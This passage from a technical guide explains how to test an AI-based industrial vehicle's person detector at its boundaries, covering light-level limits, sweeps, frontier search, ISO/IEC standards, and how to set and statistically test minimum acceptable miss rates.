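Suppose the vehicle has a light sensor and code that should stop it below 10 lux. If the programmer wrote "stop at 10 or less", the vehicle also stops at 10.0 lux, and the two-value form reveals the mistake. If the programmer wrote "stop at exactly 9.9", the code passes at both 9.9 and 10.0, and only the test at 9.8 reveals the mistake. Hamburg and Roman work through ten faulty versions of a similar check on the minimum length of a login name. The two-value form catches eight, and the other two need the three-value form.

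Some faults stay hidden because the program behaves the same way on both sides of a limit. In another of their examples, a bank charges 1% of each trade but at least €1. The fee for both €100.00 and €100.01 is €1.00 whether the program applies the 1% rate or the minimum, so neither amount shows whether it applied the right one. A person in front of the vehicle can also hide a fault. The vehicle should brake at 9.9 lux because of the darkness, but if the light check is broken, it may still brake because the detector found the person. The tester should therefore check the limit in an empty yard, where the vehicle should drive on at 10.0 lux and stop at 9.9.

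### Why a learned model needs a different test

For a neural network, passing a test at the limit of a range is weak evidence about the rest of the range. Ordinary software handles 10.1 lux and 5,000 lux with the same line of code, so a few values can represent the whole group. A neural network has no explicit rule that groups these values, and its output can change anywhere in the range. The detector might find everyone at 10.0 and 10.1 lux and still miss people at 50 lux, where the camera switches from night mode to day mode.

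*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) raises a broader objection to using boundary value analysis on AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps. The method assumes that a tester can divide up the system's possible behaviour and judge it from a single output or change of state. With agents, even the input classes and possible actions may be too unstable to list.

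Fixing the value of one attribute also leaves all the others free to vary. With four levels each for rain, distance, clothing and posture, there are 256 possible combinations at exactly 10.0 lux, and a single image shows only one of them. Hamburg and Roman acknowledge that their method is not easily applied to several variables at once. They refer testers to an extension called domain analysis, which can also use values well inside and well outside each group.

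For a learned model, the tester should hold one attribute at its limit and sample the rest. For example, the tester sets the light to 10.0 lux, draws 400 random scenes in which the other attributes occur as often as expected at that light level, and counts the people the model misses. This gives a failure rate at the limit.

A tester can set the light to exactly 10.0 lux in a simulator, but not in a real yard. If the tester's light meter is accurate to 5%, the actual level at a reading of 10.0 may be anywhere from about 9.5 to 10.5 lux. The meter then can't reliably distinguish 9.9 from 10.0, so the tester needs wider steps, such as 8, 10 and 12 lux.

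### Four kinds of boundary

The description of the domain includes only one kind of boundary, the limit of the permitted range. An AI system has at least three other kinds, and each needs its own test.

| Boundary | Test | Expected result | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit of the permitted range: 10 lux | Scenes at 9.9 and 10.0 lux, with the other attributes sampled | A safe stop at 9.9; people found at the required rate at 10.0 | The vehicle drives on at 9.9, or misses too many people at 10.0 |
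| Limit created by preprocessing or the sensor | Scenes just on either side of the technical limit | The same performance on both sides | Misses jump although the scene has hardly changed |
| Decision threshold: 0.50 | Scores of 0.49 and 0.50 sent directly to the braking code | The vehicle keeps its speed at 0.49 and slows at 0.50 | A wrong comparison or rounding shifts the threshold |
| The model's decision boundary | Pairs of nearly identical scenes, one with the person found and one with the person missed | The pairs lie outside the domain | A small change inside the domain makes the detector miss someone |

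Preprocessing limits are easy to overlook. Suppose the software discards every detection less than 16 pixels tall. A standing person 1.75 m tall occupies exactly 16 pixels of image height at 25 m, so the filter keeps that person up to that distance. But a crouching person 1 m tall shrinks to 16 pixels at about 14 m, and the software discards the detection from there to 25 m. Testing with a standing dummy at 25 m would not reveal this.

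Sensor saturation is a similar problem. An ordinary 8-bit image cannot record a brightness above 255. If sunlit wet concrete and a white jacket in front of it both reach 255, the outline of the jacket disappears, and later processing cannot restore it. The tester can ask the developers for a list of such limits and count how many pixels reach 0 or 255 as the light changes.

The decision threshold is a number in ordinary code, so boundary value analysis works well there. Suppose a vehicle should slow down at scores of 0.50 or higher, and its chip stores scores as whole numbers from 0 to 255. A score of 0.50 becomes 127.5, which the chip rounds down to 127, or 0.498. This is below the threshold, so the vehicle keeps its speed when it should slow down.

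The tester should also count the scenes that score just above the threshold. Suppose two detectors with a threshold of 0.50 each miss 2 people in 400 scenes. The first gives another 30 people scores between 0.50 and 0.55, while the second gives everyone else at least 0.80. Their failure rates are equal, but a slightly dirty lens could make the first detector miss many more people.

When the threshold is 0.50, the decision boundary consists of all the scenes that the model scores at exactly 0.50. Nobody wrote this boundary down, so the tester has to search for it. Lowering the threshold to 0.40 moves the boundary, and so does retraining the model with the threshold unchanged.

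### Just outside the permitted range

At 9.9 lux, the vehicle must respond safely, even though it is not required to detect the person. Recital 75 of the AI Act gives safe interruption only as an example of a technical solution. Under the stricter interpretation in AESIA's guide, a system must be prepared to interrupt its operation in a controlled way whenever its robustness cannot be adequately guaranteed.

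The right response depends on the system. A speech recogniser can reject a recording in a language it does not support, and a tool that ranks job applicants can pass an unreadable application to a person. A vehicle that brakes hard in a gateway may cause a collision behind it, so its manufacturer has to specify how quickly it slows down and where it may stop.

The vehicle's own light sensor also has a tolerance. Suppose it is accurate to 5%, so that it may show 10.3 when the true value is 9.9. To be safe, the manufacturer could stop the vehicle at any reading below 10.5. The vehicle then always stops when the true light is below 10 lux, but it may also stop at up to about 11 lux, which is inside the domain. Three expected results follow:

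- At 9.9 lux and below, the vehicle must stop.
- From 10.0 to 11.0 lux, it may either stop or continue to detect people at the required rate.
- At 11.1 lux and above, it must not stop because of the light.

The tester can then check the edges of the middle zone, at 9.9 and 11.1 lux. Hamburg and Roman do the same for the bank's fee. They test at €99.49 and €100.50 because trades from €99.50 to €100.49 cost €1.00 under both rules.

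A test outside the range should break only one limit. If the tester tries 9.9 lux and 10.1 mm of rain together and the vehicle stops, the light check alone may have stopped it, so the test could miss a broken rain check. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Software and systems engineering* (2020), a draft of the test-technique standard 29119-4, describes one invalid value per test as the usual approach for this reason. The lower end of the rain range needs no such test because rainfall cannot be negative.

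According to the same draft, specifications often leave out invalid inputs. Testers then rely on experience and imagination, and different testers choose different cases. Before testing begins, an assessor should therefore ask the manufacturer to specify how the system should respond to inputs outside each limit.

### Sweeps and bisection

Values at and beside a limit do not show how performance changes on the way there. For that the tester runs a sweep, which moves one attribute through its range in steps:

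1. Choose values on both sides of the limit, close together near it and further apart elsewhere. Over a range as wide as the vehicle's, ratios work better than equal steps, because 10 lux more makes a difference at 20 lux but not at 50,000.
2. Draw a random set of scenes and render each one at every light level, so that only the light differs.
3. Switch off the light check in the simulator. Otherwise the vehicle stops below 10 lux, and the tester learns nothing about the detector there.
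4. Plot the failure rate against the distance from the limit.
5. Add more values wherever the rate changes sharply.

The table shows part of an invented sweep with an early version of the detector.

| Light (lux) | Distance from the limit (lux) | People missed in 400 scenes | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 outside | 36 | 9% |
| 9 | 1 outside | 20 | 5% |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 2% |
| 12 | 2 inside | 6 | 1.5% |
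| 20 | 10 inside | 2 | 0.5% |
| 40 | 30 inside | 1 | 0.25% |
| 50 | 40 inside | 14 | 3.5% |
| 60 | 50 inside | 1 | 0.25% |

The failure rate rises steadily towards the limit and more than doubles 1 lux beyond it. The detector therefore has little margin if a lamp fails or the light sensor is wrong. In this example, the peak at 50 lux comes from the camera's change of mode, not from the limit. A tester who had gone straight from 40 to 60 lux would have missed it.

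Bisection locates a change more precisely. Suppose the detector finds the person in one scene at 20 lux but misses them at 10 lux. The tester tries the midpoint, 15 lux, and the detector finds the person, so a change lies between 10 and 15 lux. At 12.5 lux it misses them, so a change lies between 12.5 and 15 lux. Each test halves the interval, and seven tests narrow it from 10 lux wide to less than 0.1 lux.

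Bisection finds one crossing, but there may be others. When the results at the two ends differ, the number of crossings between them is odd, so there may be three or five. When the results are the same, bisection cannot start, even though the detector might fail in a narrow band between the ends. For example, if the detector finds the person at 40 and 60 lux but not at 50, bisection from 40 and 60 lux would miss both crossings. The tester should therefore sweep the range first, in steps narrower than the smallest band that matters, and use bisection only where the sweep shows a change.

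Bisection is also less reliable for failure rates than for single scenes. When a tester is looking for the point where the rate crosses 1%, chance can put an estimate on the wrong side of 1%, which sends the search into the wrong half. Using the same scenes at every level and repeating measurements near the suspected crossing both reduce this problem. *Where Does Balance Break?* (2026) addresses a related problem in testing video game balance, where the same settings can produce different outcomes. Its tool, BBExplorer, searches for boundaries under such variation with a limited number of simulations.

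### Searching for the frontier

A sweep varies one attribute, but the detector's decision boundary depends on all of them together. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (Riccio and Tonella, 2020) presents DeepJanus, an early tool that can change many features of an input during one search. It looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it does not. Riccio and Tonella call these pairs the frontier of behaviours. A system passes their quality check if its frontier lies outside the inputs it is supposed to handle.

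They tested a classifier of handwritten digits and a simulated car that had to stay in its lane. DeepJanus represents digits and roads as curves and shifts the points that define them, so the results look more realistic than images with altered pixels. It uses an evolutionary search, which repeatedly modifies candidates and keeps the best, with two goals:

- **Reach the frontier.** For each digit, the program takes the classifier's confidence in the correct answer and subtracts its highest confidence in any wrong answer. The result is positive if the classifier is right and negative if it is wrong. A pair whose two results have a negative product lies across the frontier.
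- **Cover the frontier.** The two inputs in a pair should be as similar as possible, but the pair should differ from those already found. In early trials without this second condition, the search tended to get stuck in a small part of the frontier.

DeepJanus was run on a good and a poor version of each system, and the failing inputs were then checked to see how many were valid. A digit was valid if someone recruited online recognised it as the original digit. A road was valid if its bends met American design guidelines, which require a radius of at least 47 feet (14 m) at 15 miles per hour.

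| System | Version | Failing inputs checked | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier | Good: 99.11% accuracy | 90 | 69 |
| Digit classifier | Poor: 84.34% accuracy | 90 | 82 |
| Car | Good: trained on varied roads | 142 | 1 |
| Car | Poor: trained on one winding road | 229 | 56 |

The search clearly distinguishes the two cars, since the good one left its lane on only one valid road. The digit result is less reassuring because even the classifier with 99.11% accuracy failed on 69 images that a person could read, although people were less confident about these than about the poor classifier's images.

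Riccio and Tonella also measured how far the frontier lay from a simple reference input, such as a straight road. For digits, the failing images were 2.6% further away with the good classifier, a small but statistically significant difference. For the car, they describe the good system's frontier as significantly larger, but the difference on failing roads was not significant at the 5% level they use elsewhere. A count of valid failures is therefore easier to interpret than a distance, though it is not a failure rate because the inputs come from a deliberate search for failures.

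For the vehicle, a similar search could vary the light, rain, distance, clothing and posture. It might return two scenes with the same worker, where the detector finds the worker at 22.1 m but misses them at 22.3 m. Both distances are inside the domain, so the developer should investigate. One such miss does not mean the detector fails the requirement, which allows it to miss up to 1% of people in corner case A.

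### Boundaries in the rules of an AI agent

Research from 2026 extends boundary testing to AI agents that carry out requests in conversation. The boundaries for these agents often come from written rules. In *AdaT²* (2026), a boundary separates users' requests that the agent must handle differently. For example, the agent must handle a request to raise a debit card's daily cash limit differently depending on whether it has already raised the limit in the last 24 hours.

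The tester therefore has to control the account's history as well as the message. A boundary test covers only the side its request falls on, so each boundary needs at least two tests. To apply boundary value analysis to the 24-hour limit, a tester could send the request one minute before the limit and one minute after it. The tester could then hold the time at its limit and sample the rest by varying how the customer phrases the request.

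Testers still have to find where such rules apply. *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) describes AgentEval, a tool that uses a graph of the agent's workflow to choose where to test. To test whether the graph helps, the study compares the full tool with simpler versions. One generates tests from recorded conversations without the graph, and another picks a random conversation turn and alters the workflow there.

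*AgentAssay* (2026) measures coverage as the share of boundaries that a set of tests has reached in the parameters an agent passes to its software tools. A boundary counts as reached once a single run has used a value at or near it. If tests reach 17 of 20 boundaries, coverage is 85%, even if the agent responds wrongly at all 17. By the same measure, one image at 10.0 lux would cover the vehicle's lower light limit. Coverage helps testers notice untested limits, but it cannot replace the failure rate at each limit.

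### When the right answer is uncertain

Near a boundary, the tester may not know which side a case is on. If a position tag is accurate to 0.3 m, a person whose tag shows 25.1 m may be inside or outside the 25 m limit. The tester can use a more precise tag or, as with disputed labels, report the failure rate with and without the doubtful cases.

The correct label for an image may also be unclear, as it is for a digit halfway between 5 and 9. Only one person judged each image in Riccio and Tonella's recognition test, so a different judge might have called some of the 69 "valid" images invalid.

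Human recognition also shouldn't decide whether a test image is valid for the vehicle. An unreadable digit may have no right answer, but a worker 24 m away in heavy rain is there even if nobody can see them in the image. Removing that scene from the test as invalid would hide the danger. If people can't find the worker either, the manufacturer needs another sensor or a smaller domain.

### What the software-testing standards recommend

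The test oracle problem is the difficulty of determining the correct result of a test. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 29119-11, *Software and systems engineering* (2020), describes it as the main challenge in testing AI-based systems. The report also covers metamorphic testing, which reduces the need for labels by checking how two outputs relate to each other. If the detector reports a person at 24.9 m, it should still report them at 24.5 m when nothing else has changed. Otherwise it has either missed a person in the second image or reported one who wasn't there in the first. The method does not reveal the error if the detector misses the person in both images.

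The ISO/IEC report does not list boundary value analysis in its chapter on black-box testing, which means testing a system without looking inside it. The methods it lists include combinatorial testing, back-to-back testing (comparing the outputs of two systems or versions on the same inputs), A/B testing and exploratory testing. The report is still current, and ISO/IEC closed its latest review on 5 March 2026.

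ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the technical specification TS 42119-2, gives boundary value analysis and equivalence partitioning as examples of test design techniques. It bases the choice of techniques on risk. The tester identifies what could go wrong, ranks the risks by likelihood and severity, and selects tests for the risks that testing can reduce. It also states that the labels in a dataset, its "ground truth", do not always match the real world.

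The specification divides testing into levels, which suit different kinds of boundary. Unit tests examine code outside the model, such as the light check and the comparison with 0.50. Integration tests examine how components work together and can reveal that the filter discards crouching people. Model tests include sampling at a limit and searching for the frontier. Only a test of the whole system can show whether the vehicle stops safely at 9.9 lux.

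ISO/IEC considers it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically after the system goes into service. This is particularly important for boundaries after retraining, because a new version of the detector may keep the 10 lux limit and the 0.50 threshold, but its decision boundary will have moved. The tester therefore has to repeat the sweep and the search.

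## Setting the minimum acceptable level

A sweep or a search shows where the detector is weakest, but the manufacturer still has to decide how much weakness is acceptable. For corner case A, the limit is 1% of people missed, or a minimum of 99% found. Neither EU law nor the ISO/IEC draft gives such a number, so the manufacturer has to derive it and be able to defend it.

### Why the level comes before the test

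Suppose the manufacturer tests 400 scenes of corner case A without first setting a limit, and the detector misses six people, or 1.5%. The team then sets a limit of 2% because heavy rain is rare and the vehicle has a bumper switch. Both points are true. But if the detector had missed ten people, or 2.5%, the team could have used the same points to justify a limit of 3%, so the detector could not have failed the test.

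Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, providers must also by law set limits before testing. In the European Commission's online edition, paragraph 8 of *Article 9* requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A probabilistic threshold limits how often the system may fail, such as the 1% limit for the vehicle.

In the draft of Part 3 of its robustness series, ISO/IEC expects the developer to set thresholds at inception, before designing the system, and to justify them in the documentation. The developer must base them on the task, the domain, the specific use and its context, along with existing knowledge and good practice. The tester then compares each part of the domain with its own threshold.

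A system counts as robust under the draft if its measured failure rate is lower than the threshold. On a literal reading, a detector that misses 4 people in 400 fails a threshold of 1%, although it satisfies a limit of "at most 1%". The manufacturer should record whether a failure rate equal to the threshold is acceptable.

A developer who sets no threshold at inception must set one during design and development, taking a baseline performance evaluation into account. This is practical because the developer may not know at the start what a camera can achieve in heavy rain. It also leaves a loophole, because a team could build the detector, measure a miss rate of 3%, and then set the threshold at 3.5%, all before the formal assessment. An assessor should therefore ask when the team chose the threshold and what it already knew about the detector.

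Some robustness measures don't suit a pass mark. One method in the draft estimates the smallest input change that would alter a network's decision, and another measures how curved the network's output space is. ISO/IEC recommends both only for comparing models.

### Four ways to derive a level

The most direct way is to start from the harm that the manufacturer considers tolerable and work back to a miss rate. All the figures in this calculation are invented:

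1. The manufacturer tolerates one serious injury a year in corner case A for every 1,000 vehicles.
2. It estimates that 1 in 500 missed slow-downs there ends in a serious injury, because most people step aside and the bumper switch protects most of the others. The 1,000 vehicles may therefore miss 500 slow-downs a year between them, or 0.5 each.
3. Each vehicle has 20,000 encounters with people a year, of which 0.25%, or 50, fall in corner case A.
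4. The permitted miss rate is 0.5 ÷ 50 = 1%.

The permitted rate is only as reliable as the estimates used to calculate it. The figure of 50 encounters a year is based on the assumption that rain, darkness and distance are unrelated. At sites where heavy rain falls mostly at night, corner case A makes up 0.5% of encounters, as calculated earlier. A vehicle there has 100 such encounters a year, so the permitted rate falls to 0.5%. To keep the limit at 1%, a manufacturer would have to halve the vehicle's exposure at those sites, for example by restricting its use on wet nights. The estimate of 1 injury in 500 misses is even less certain, because near misses often go unrecorded. If the true figure is 1 in 100, the permitted rate at the original site is 0.2%.

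Regulators of self-driving vehicles face the same task on a larger scale. The EU's type-approval rules, published on EUR-Lex, set out criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept deals with the relevant traffic scenarios, hazards and risks. Guidance on these rules from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has an appendix on safety targets and acceptance criteria.

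A manufacturer can also derive a level from human performance. Suppose experienced drivers watch video from corner case A and miss 3% of the people in it. A limit of 3% would require the detector to do no worse than these drivers, but it would allow 1.5 missed slow-downs a year, three times the tolerable number. The measurement also depends on the drivers, who may be more alert in a short trial than at the end of a night shift. People see badly in the dark and the rain, so matching them in those conditions is a low standard.

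In tests with deliberately manipulated images, testers often limit the change to each pixel to a small value, such as 8/255 of the brightness range, because of how sensitive human vision is (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025, *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems*). This limit determines how difficult the test is, but not how often the system may fail it.

The level can also come from an existing system. If the camera replaces a laser scanner that missed 2% of people in corner case A, the manufacturer can require the camera to miss no more. A final robustness assessment of the old system makes such comparisons easier. ISO/IEC's draft recommends one when an organisation retires a system, because the results can help in designing its successor. The comparison shows whether the new system is worse than the old one, but not whether the old one was safe enough. Customers may have accepted its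 weakness only because their drivers knew to take care in the rain.

Finally, the manufacturer can look at the state of the art, meaning what the best comparable systems achieve. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* describes "appropriate", "state of the art" and residual risk (the risk that remains after controls are applied) as criteria in the Act for judging a provider's controls. Benchmarks can provide some of the evidence. Tamponi and colleagues mention RobustBench, which compares models under deliberate attack, and WILDS, which tests them on data that differs from their training data. They also warn that benchmarks can become obsolete within months.

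| Basis | Miss rate it suggests (invented) | Missed slow-downs per vehicle a year in corner case A |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerable harm | 1% | 0.5 |
| Human performance | 3% | 1.5 |
| Existing system | 2% | 1.0 |
| State of the art | 1.5% | 0.75 |

The limit should be based on tolerable harm, because only that basis takes into account what happens after a miss. The other bases are useful checks. If the best competing detector misses 1.5%, a limit of 1% may be hard to reach, and the manufacturer may need to add a sensor or remove heavy rain from the domain. If competitors miss only 0.3%, an assessor can ask why this manufacturer needs 1%.

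### The TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue

The certification company TÜV AUSTRIA has been developing an audit catalogue for AI systems with Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. Schweighofer and colleagues describe the current version, which they base on the three elements that Nessler and colleagues consider necessary: a precisely defined domain, minimum performance requirements and a statistical test on independent random samples.

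Nessler and colleagues derive the minimum requirements for a learned model from risk analysis, treating the likelihood of a failure as a variable. The risk analysis sets a target for that likelihood, such as the vehicle's 1%, and the developer has to produce a model that meets it. Engineers usually treat the likelihood as given, by contrast. If a brake valve fails once in 100,000 uses, that figure goes into the risk analysis.

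Schweighofer and colleagues turn this idea into a procedure:

1. **List the requirements** before development or in its early stages. Separate those that a tester can measure from those that need a qualitative judgement, such as whether a person can intervene in time.
2. **Set initial thresholds** based on the business case and any legal obligations.
3. **Refine the thresholds** through a risk analysis.
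4. **Choose metrics** that a tester can compute on independent test data.
5. **Set the significance level**, which is the accepted probability of passing a system that does not meet the requirement. Particularly critical requirements can have a stricter level.

The business case might require that the vehicle slow down in at most 2% of empty scenes, because customers will not buy a vehicle that keeps braking for shadows. The risk analysis adds a second limit, that the vehicle miss at most 1% of the slow-downs needed in corner case A. The manufacturer needs both limits, since a vehicle that always drives slowly would never miss a slow-down but would fail the first limit. Nessler and colleagues similarly note that passengers can fairly expect a robotaxi to take them towards their destination as well as to be safe.

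To pass, a system needs statistical evidence that it meets every minimum requirement, so a measured rate slightly below the limit may not be enough. The auditors also examine how the developer set the requirements. In past audits, some developers had not properly considered the impact of wrong predictions, which makes step 3 impossible to do well. Others had chosen a metric that ignored the relevant risks, such as accuracy without precision and recall. For example, if only 1% of images contain a person, a detector that never reports anyone is 99% accurate.

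The catalogue does not supply the numbers either. According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the significance level should depend on how much residual risk the developers are willing to bear. The vehicle's developers bear the commercial risk, but the people in the yard could be injured, so an assessor should check that the manufacturer has considered both risks.

The resulting certificate also has limited legal weight. It confirms that a system met the catalogue's own requirements, but the scheme is neither accredited nor part of the conformity assessment under the AI Act. Schweighofer and colleagues do expect the scheme to meet the coming standards.

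### How the Fraunhofer catalogue differs

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, deliberately contains no minimum values, because a threshold that suits one application may be too low or too restrictive for another. In its example of two systems that read handwriting, a mistake is more acceptable in the one that suggests how to complete a word than in the one that verifies signatures on contracts.

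The developer first estimates how often each kind of disturbance occurs, how strong it can be and what damage an error could do. The developer then defines the application boundary, the level of disturbance up to which the system should still work correctly. Inside that boundary, the developer sets and justifies a target interval for each type of disturbance. The intervals can vary with the risk and the strength of the disturbance. For example, the vehicle's manufacturer might accept at most 0.2% of people missed in rain of up to 4 mm per hour and 1% in corner case A.

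Both catalogues start from risk and leave the numbers to the developer. They differ most in what happens when a system falls short of its target. Suppose a large test shows that the detector misses 1.5% of people in corner case A. The detector then does not meet its minimum requirement under the TÜV AUSTRIA catalogue, whereas under the Fraunhofer catalogue the assessor records a discrepancy, which does not automatically mean that the system fails.

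The assessor then weighs the discrepancy against the system's other qualities. Poretschkin and colleagues say a discrepancy may be tolerable if it stays within reasonable limits and the developer can plausibly show that a trade-off makes it unavoidable. For example, the manufacturer might argue that it could reach 1% only by storing identifiable video of workers for further training, which would conflict with data protection.

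This flexibility suits an assessment that covers fairness, transparency and data protection as well as reliability, because improving one can harm another, but it suits a safety limit less well. If a manufacturer bases a 1% limit on the number of injuries it considers tolerable, better data protection does not make additional injuries tolerable. A developer who uses the Fraunhofer catalogue for such a system should state before the test which targets are also minimum acceptable levels.

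### Why an overall average is not enough

The earlier test of 10,000 images showed that an average can hide a failure, and a limit on the average has the same weakness. Suppose the manufacturer allows the detector to miss at most 0.2% of people across the whole domain. The detector performs well in most conditions but badly in corner case A:

| Condition | Encounters a year | People missed | Miss rate |
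|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case A | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Everywhere else | 19,950 | about 20 | 0.1% |
| Whole domain | 20,000 | about 30 | about 0.15% |

Weighting each condition's miss rate by its share of encounters gives an overall miss rate of 0.25% × 20% + 99.75% × 0.1%, or about 0.15%. The detector passes, although it misses 10 people a year in corner case A, 20 times the tolerable number. It would still pass if it missed 40% of the people in that case.

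Tightening the overall limit would be an inefficient fix. To guarantee at most 0.5 misses in corner case A, the manufacturer would have to allow at most 0.5 misses across all 20,000 encounters, a rate of 0.0025%. This would require far better performance in ordinary conditions than the manufacturer needs.

Schweighofer and colleagues show the same effect with a system that inspects painted metal parts, 80% of them blue and 20% red. On a random sample from production, the system can reach 80% accuracy even if it judges every red part wrongly, provided it judges every blue part correctly. If the sample contains equal numbers of each colour, 80% accuracy means that the system judges at least 60% of the red parts correctly. Equal numbers therefore make a weakness on one colour easier to detect, but the result no longer shows how often the system will be right in production.

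An estimate of how many people the vehicle will fail to detect in a year should weight the miss rates by frequency, but finding out where the misses occur requires separate rates.

There is a reasonable argument for using the average. In the table, twice as many misses occur outside corner case A as inside it. Halving the miss rate everywhere else would prevent about 10 misses a year, as many as making the detector perfect in corner case A. If every miss did equal harm, the less expensive improvement would be better.

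But a miss in the dark and the rain is much more likely to injure someone than one on a bright, dry day, when people can see the vehicle coming and its brakes work better. The risk in corner case A also falls repeatedly on the same few people who work outside at night. Separate limits protect them even when the total number of misses is low. Schweighofer and colleagues found in their audits that developers sometimes ignored systematic weaknesses in edge cases because overall validation results seemed good enough.

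### Separate minimums or one weighted score

A manufacturer could try to correct the average by giving corner case A more weight than its frequency. Suppose the detector may miss at most 1% of people in corner case A and 0.1% elsewhere, and the manufacturer wants to replace these two limits with a single limit of 0.2% on the weighted average.

If corner case A counts for 20% of the score, a detector that exactly meets both limits scores 20% × 1% + 80% × 0.1% = 0.28% and fails. If it counts for 10%, the same detector scores 0.19% and passes. But at that weight, a detector that misses 1.5% in corner case A and 0.05% elsewhere also passes, at about 0.195%, because good results in easy conditions compensate for too many misses in the difficult one. Changing the weight or limit changes how much compensation is possible, but doesn't eliminate it as long as both conditions count.

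Separate minimums prevent this, and the provider bears most of their cost. If the manufacturer has ten corner cases and tests 400 scenes of each, it needs 4,000 scenes. A good detector can also fail by chance. If it has a 90% chance of passing each of the ten tests, and the results are independent, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten. The provider can improve these odds with larger samples or a better detector, but both cost money and may raise the price.

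With a weighted score, the provider saves on testing, but people who are often in the detector's weakest conditions bear more of the risk, and they usually have no say in the weights. A customer who sees only the final score can't tell which conditions are dangerous.

How well separate minimums work also depends on how the provider divides the domain. If the manufacturer merged corner case A with all other heavy rain, good results at short distances could hide the misses beyond 20 m. Hundreds of tiny regions, however, would leave too few test scenes in each. ISO/IEC's draft allows testers to divide the data into regions but requires them to justify the division so that it does not skew the evaluation.

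A practical compromise is to set a separate minimum for each condition in which a failure could seriously injure someone, and to use a weighted score only to compare versions that meet every minimum. The manufacturer could then choose the version with the fewest expected misses overall without accepting a dangerous weakness in any of those conditions.

### Who should choose the level

At present, providers mostly choose their own minimum levels. *Recital 74* of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) ties the "appropriate level" in Article 15 to the system's intended purpose, but providers can still set very different levels. If a provider assesses its own product, no outside body has to check the level before the product is sold.

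Nessler and colleagues objected in 2023 that the draft Act required a huge amount of documentation but no testable level of quality. They wanted the law to require minimum values based on each system's risks, rather than one number for all AI systems, and valid statistical tests of those values. Article 9 requires providers to set thresholds in advance, but a provider can satisfy that wording with a lenient threshold unless someone challenges whether it is appropriate.

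Tamponi and colleagues also fear arbitrary choices and superficial compliance, but they look to standards for a solution. A report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre calls for a few general standards, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary, but also says the general standards should be clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible, and point out that the Commission's formal request for the standards allows specifications for particular domains and uses.

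Their proposal keeps general standards for shared terms and principles and adds more detailed standards for each domain. These would list the perturbations that matter there and help providers set acceptable thresholds. Alongside them, the European standards organisations would maintain a repository with three kinds of content:

- **Methods.** The repository would link recommended practices to the risks they address. Providers could propose new methods and share their experiences, which would remain informative until an official update.
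- **Benchmarks.** It would show which benchmarks suit which tasks and types of high-risk system, and how to interpret the results.
- **Sandboxes.** These are controlled environments, supervised by national authorities, where providers can test systems in real or nearly real conditions. The repository would include sandboxes designed for particular domains.

The closest existing model they mention is an OECD catalogue of tools and metrics, which they consider a useful foundation but out of date and not designed for specific contexts. Their own repository is still a proposal.

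A common objection to stricter rules is that no single threshold suits all uses. Poretschkin and colleagues leave thresholds out of their catalogue for this reason. Tamponi and colleagues agree with the premise, and compare two medical systems that use similar neural networks to detect disease in images. Researchers tested one, which looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples, against six kinds of deliberate attack. They trained the other, which looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, on Chinese images and tested it on American ones. Both evaluations measured how well the system separated positive from negative cases before and after the change, but an acceptable drop in this measure under attack would not help determine an acceptable drop between hospitals.

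This is a good argument against one number for all AI, but not against numbers for particular uses. Industrial vehicles have enough in common for a standard to name the conditions that every manufacturer must test. Providers' contributions to a repository could help keep such a standard up to date, but they would need independent review, because a provider has an incentive to recommend methods that its own product passes.

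Better methods would still not determine how much harm is tolerable. A standard for industrial vehicles could set that limit, for example at one serious injury a year per 1,000 vehicles in a given corner case. Each manufacturer would then calculate the highest miss rate it can allow from how often its vehicles encounter that case and what protective equipment they have. A manufacturer that fits a better bumper switch could be permitted a higher miss rate, but it could not decide alone how many injuries to accept.

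## Testing a failure rate with stated confidence

The manufacturer derived the 1% limit for corner case A from the number of injuries it considers tolerable. The limit applies to the detector's true miss rate, which is the share of people it would miss across all the encounters that the corner case could produce. A tester sees only a sample of these encounters, and a detector with a true miss rate slightly above 1% can pass a test of 300 scenes by luck. The tester therefore has to state in advance what chance of passing such a detector is acceptable.

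### The hypothesis and the two errors

The tester starts with the null hypothesis that the detector is not good enough, meaning that its true failure rate is 1% or more. The detector passes only if it misses so few people that a detector with a failure rate of 1% or more would have at most a small probability, α, of doing as well. This probability, called the significance level, is usually set at 5%, which corresponds to 95% confidence. A provider who submits too little evidence fails, because a small sample cannot rule out a failure rate of 1%.

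The test can produce a false pass, which accepts a detector whose true rate is 1% or more, or a false fail, which rejects a detector that meets the requirement. The chance of a false pass is at most α, and the chance that a good detector passes is called the power of the test. A false pass can lead to somebody being injured in the yard, while a false fail delays the manufacturer and costs it money, so the tester fixes α first and then looks for a sample large enough to give reasonable power.

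A type I error is the wrongful rejection of a null hypothesis, so what counts as one depends on the hypothesis. Schweighofer and colleagues use the null hypothesis that the system is not good enough, which makes a false pass the type I error. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) uses the null hypothesis that the true failure rate is about half the permitted one, so a type I error is a false fail and a 5% significance level protects the provider. An assessor who reads "tested at the 5% level" should check which error the 5% refers to.

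Schweighofer and colleagues illustrate the test with a classifier that must be more than 90% accurate and that classifies 94 of 100 samples correctly. If its true accuracy were exactly 90%, it would do at least this well 11.7% of the time, so it does not pass at the 5% level. With 188 correct out of 200, also 94%, that probability is 3.2%, and it passes. For a fixed number of samples, lowering the significance level α reduces false passes but increases false fails, which is why they say nobody can control both errors at once. A larger sample can reduce both.

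### The upper confidence bound

A bare "pass" or "fail" doesn't show how close the result was. The tester can get the same decision, and more information, from the upper confidence bound. The standard exact method is the Clopper-Pearson bound. Suppose the detector misses 2 people in 300 scenes:

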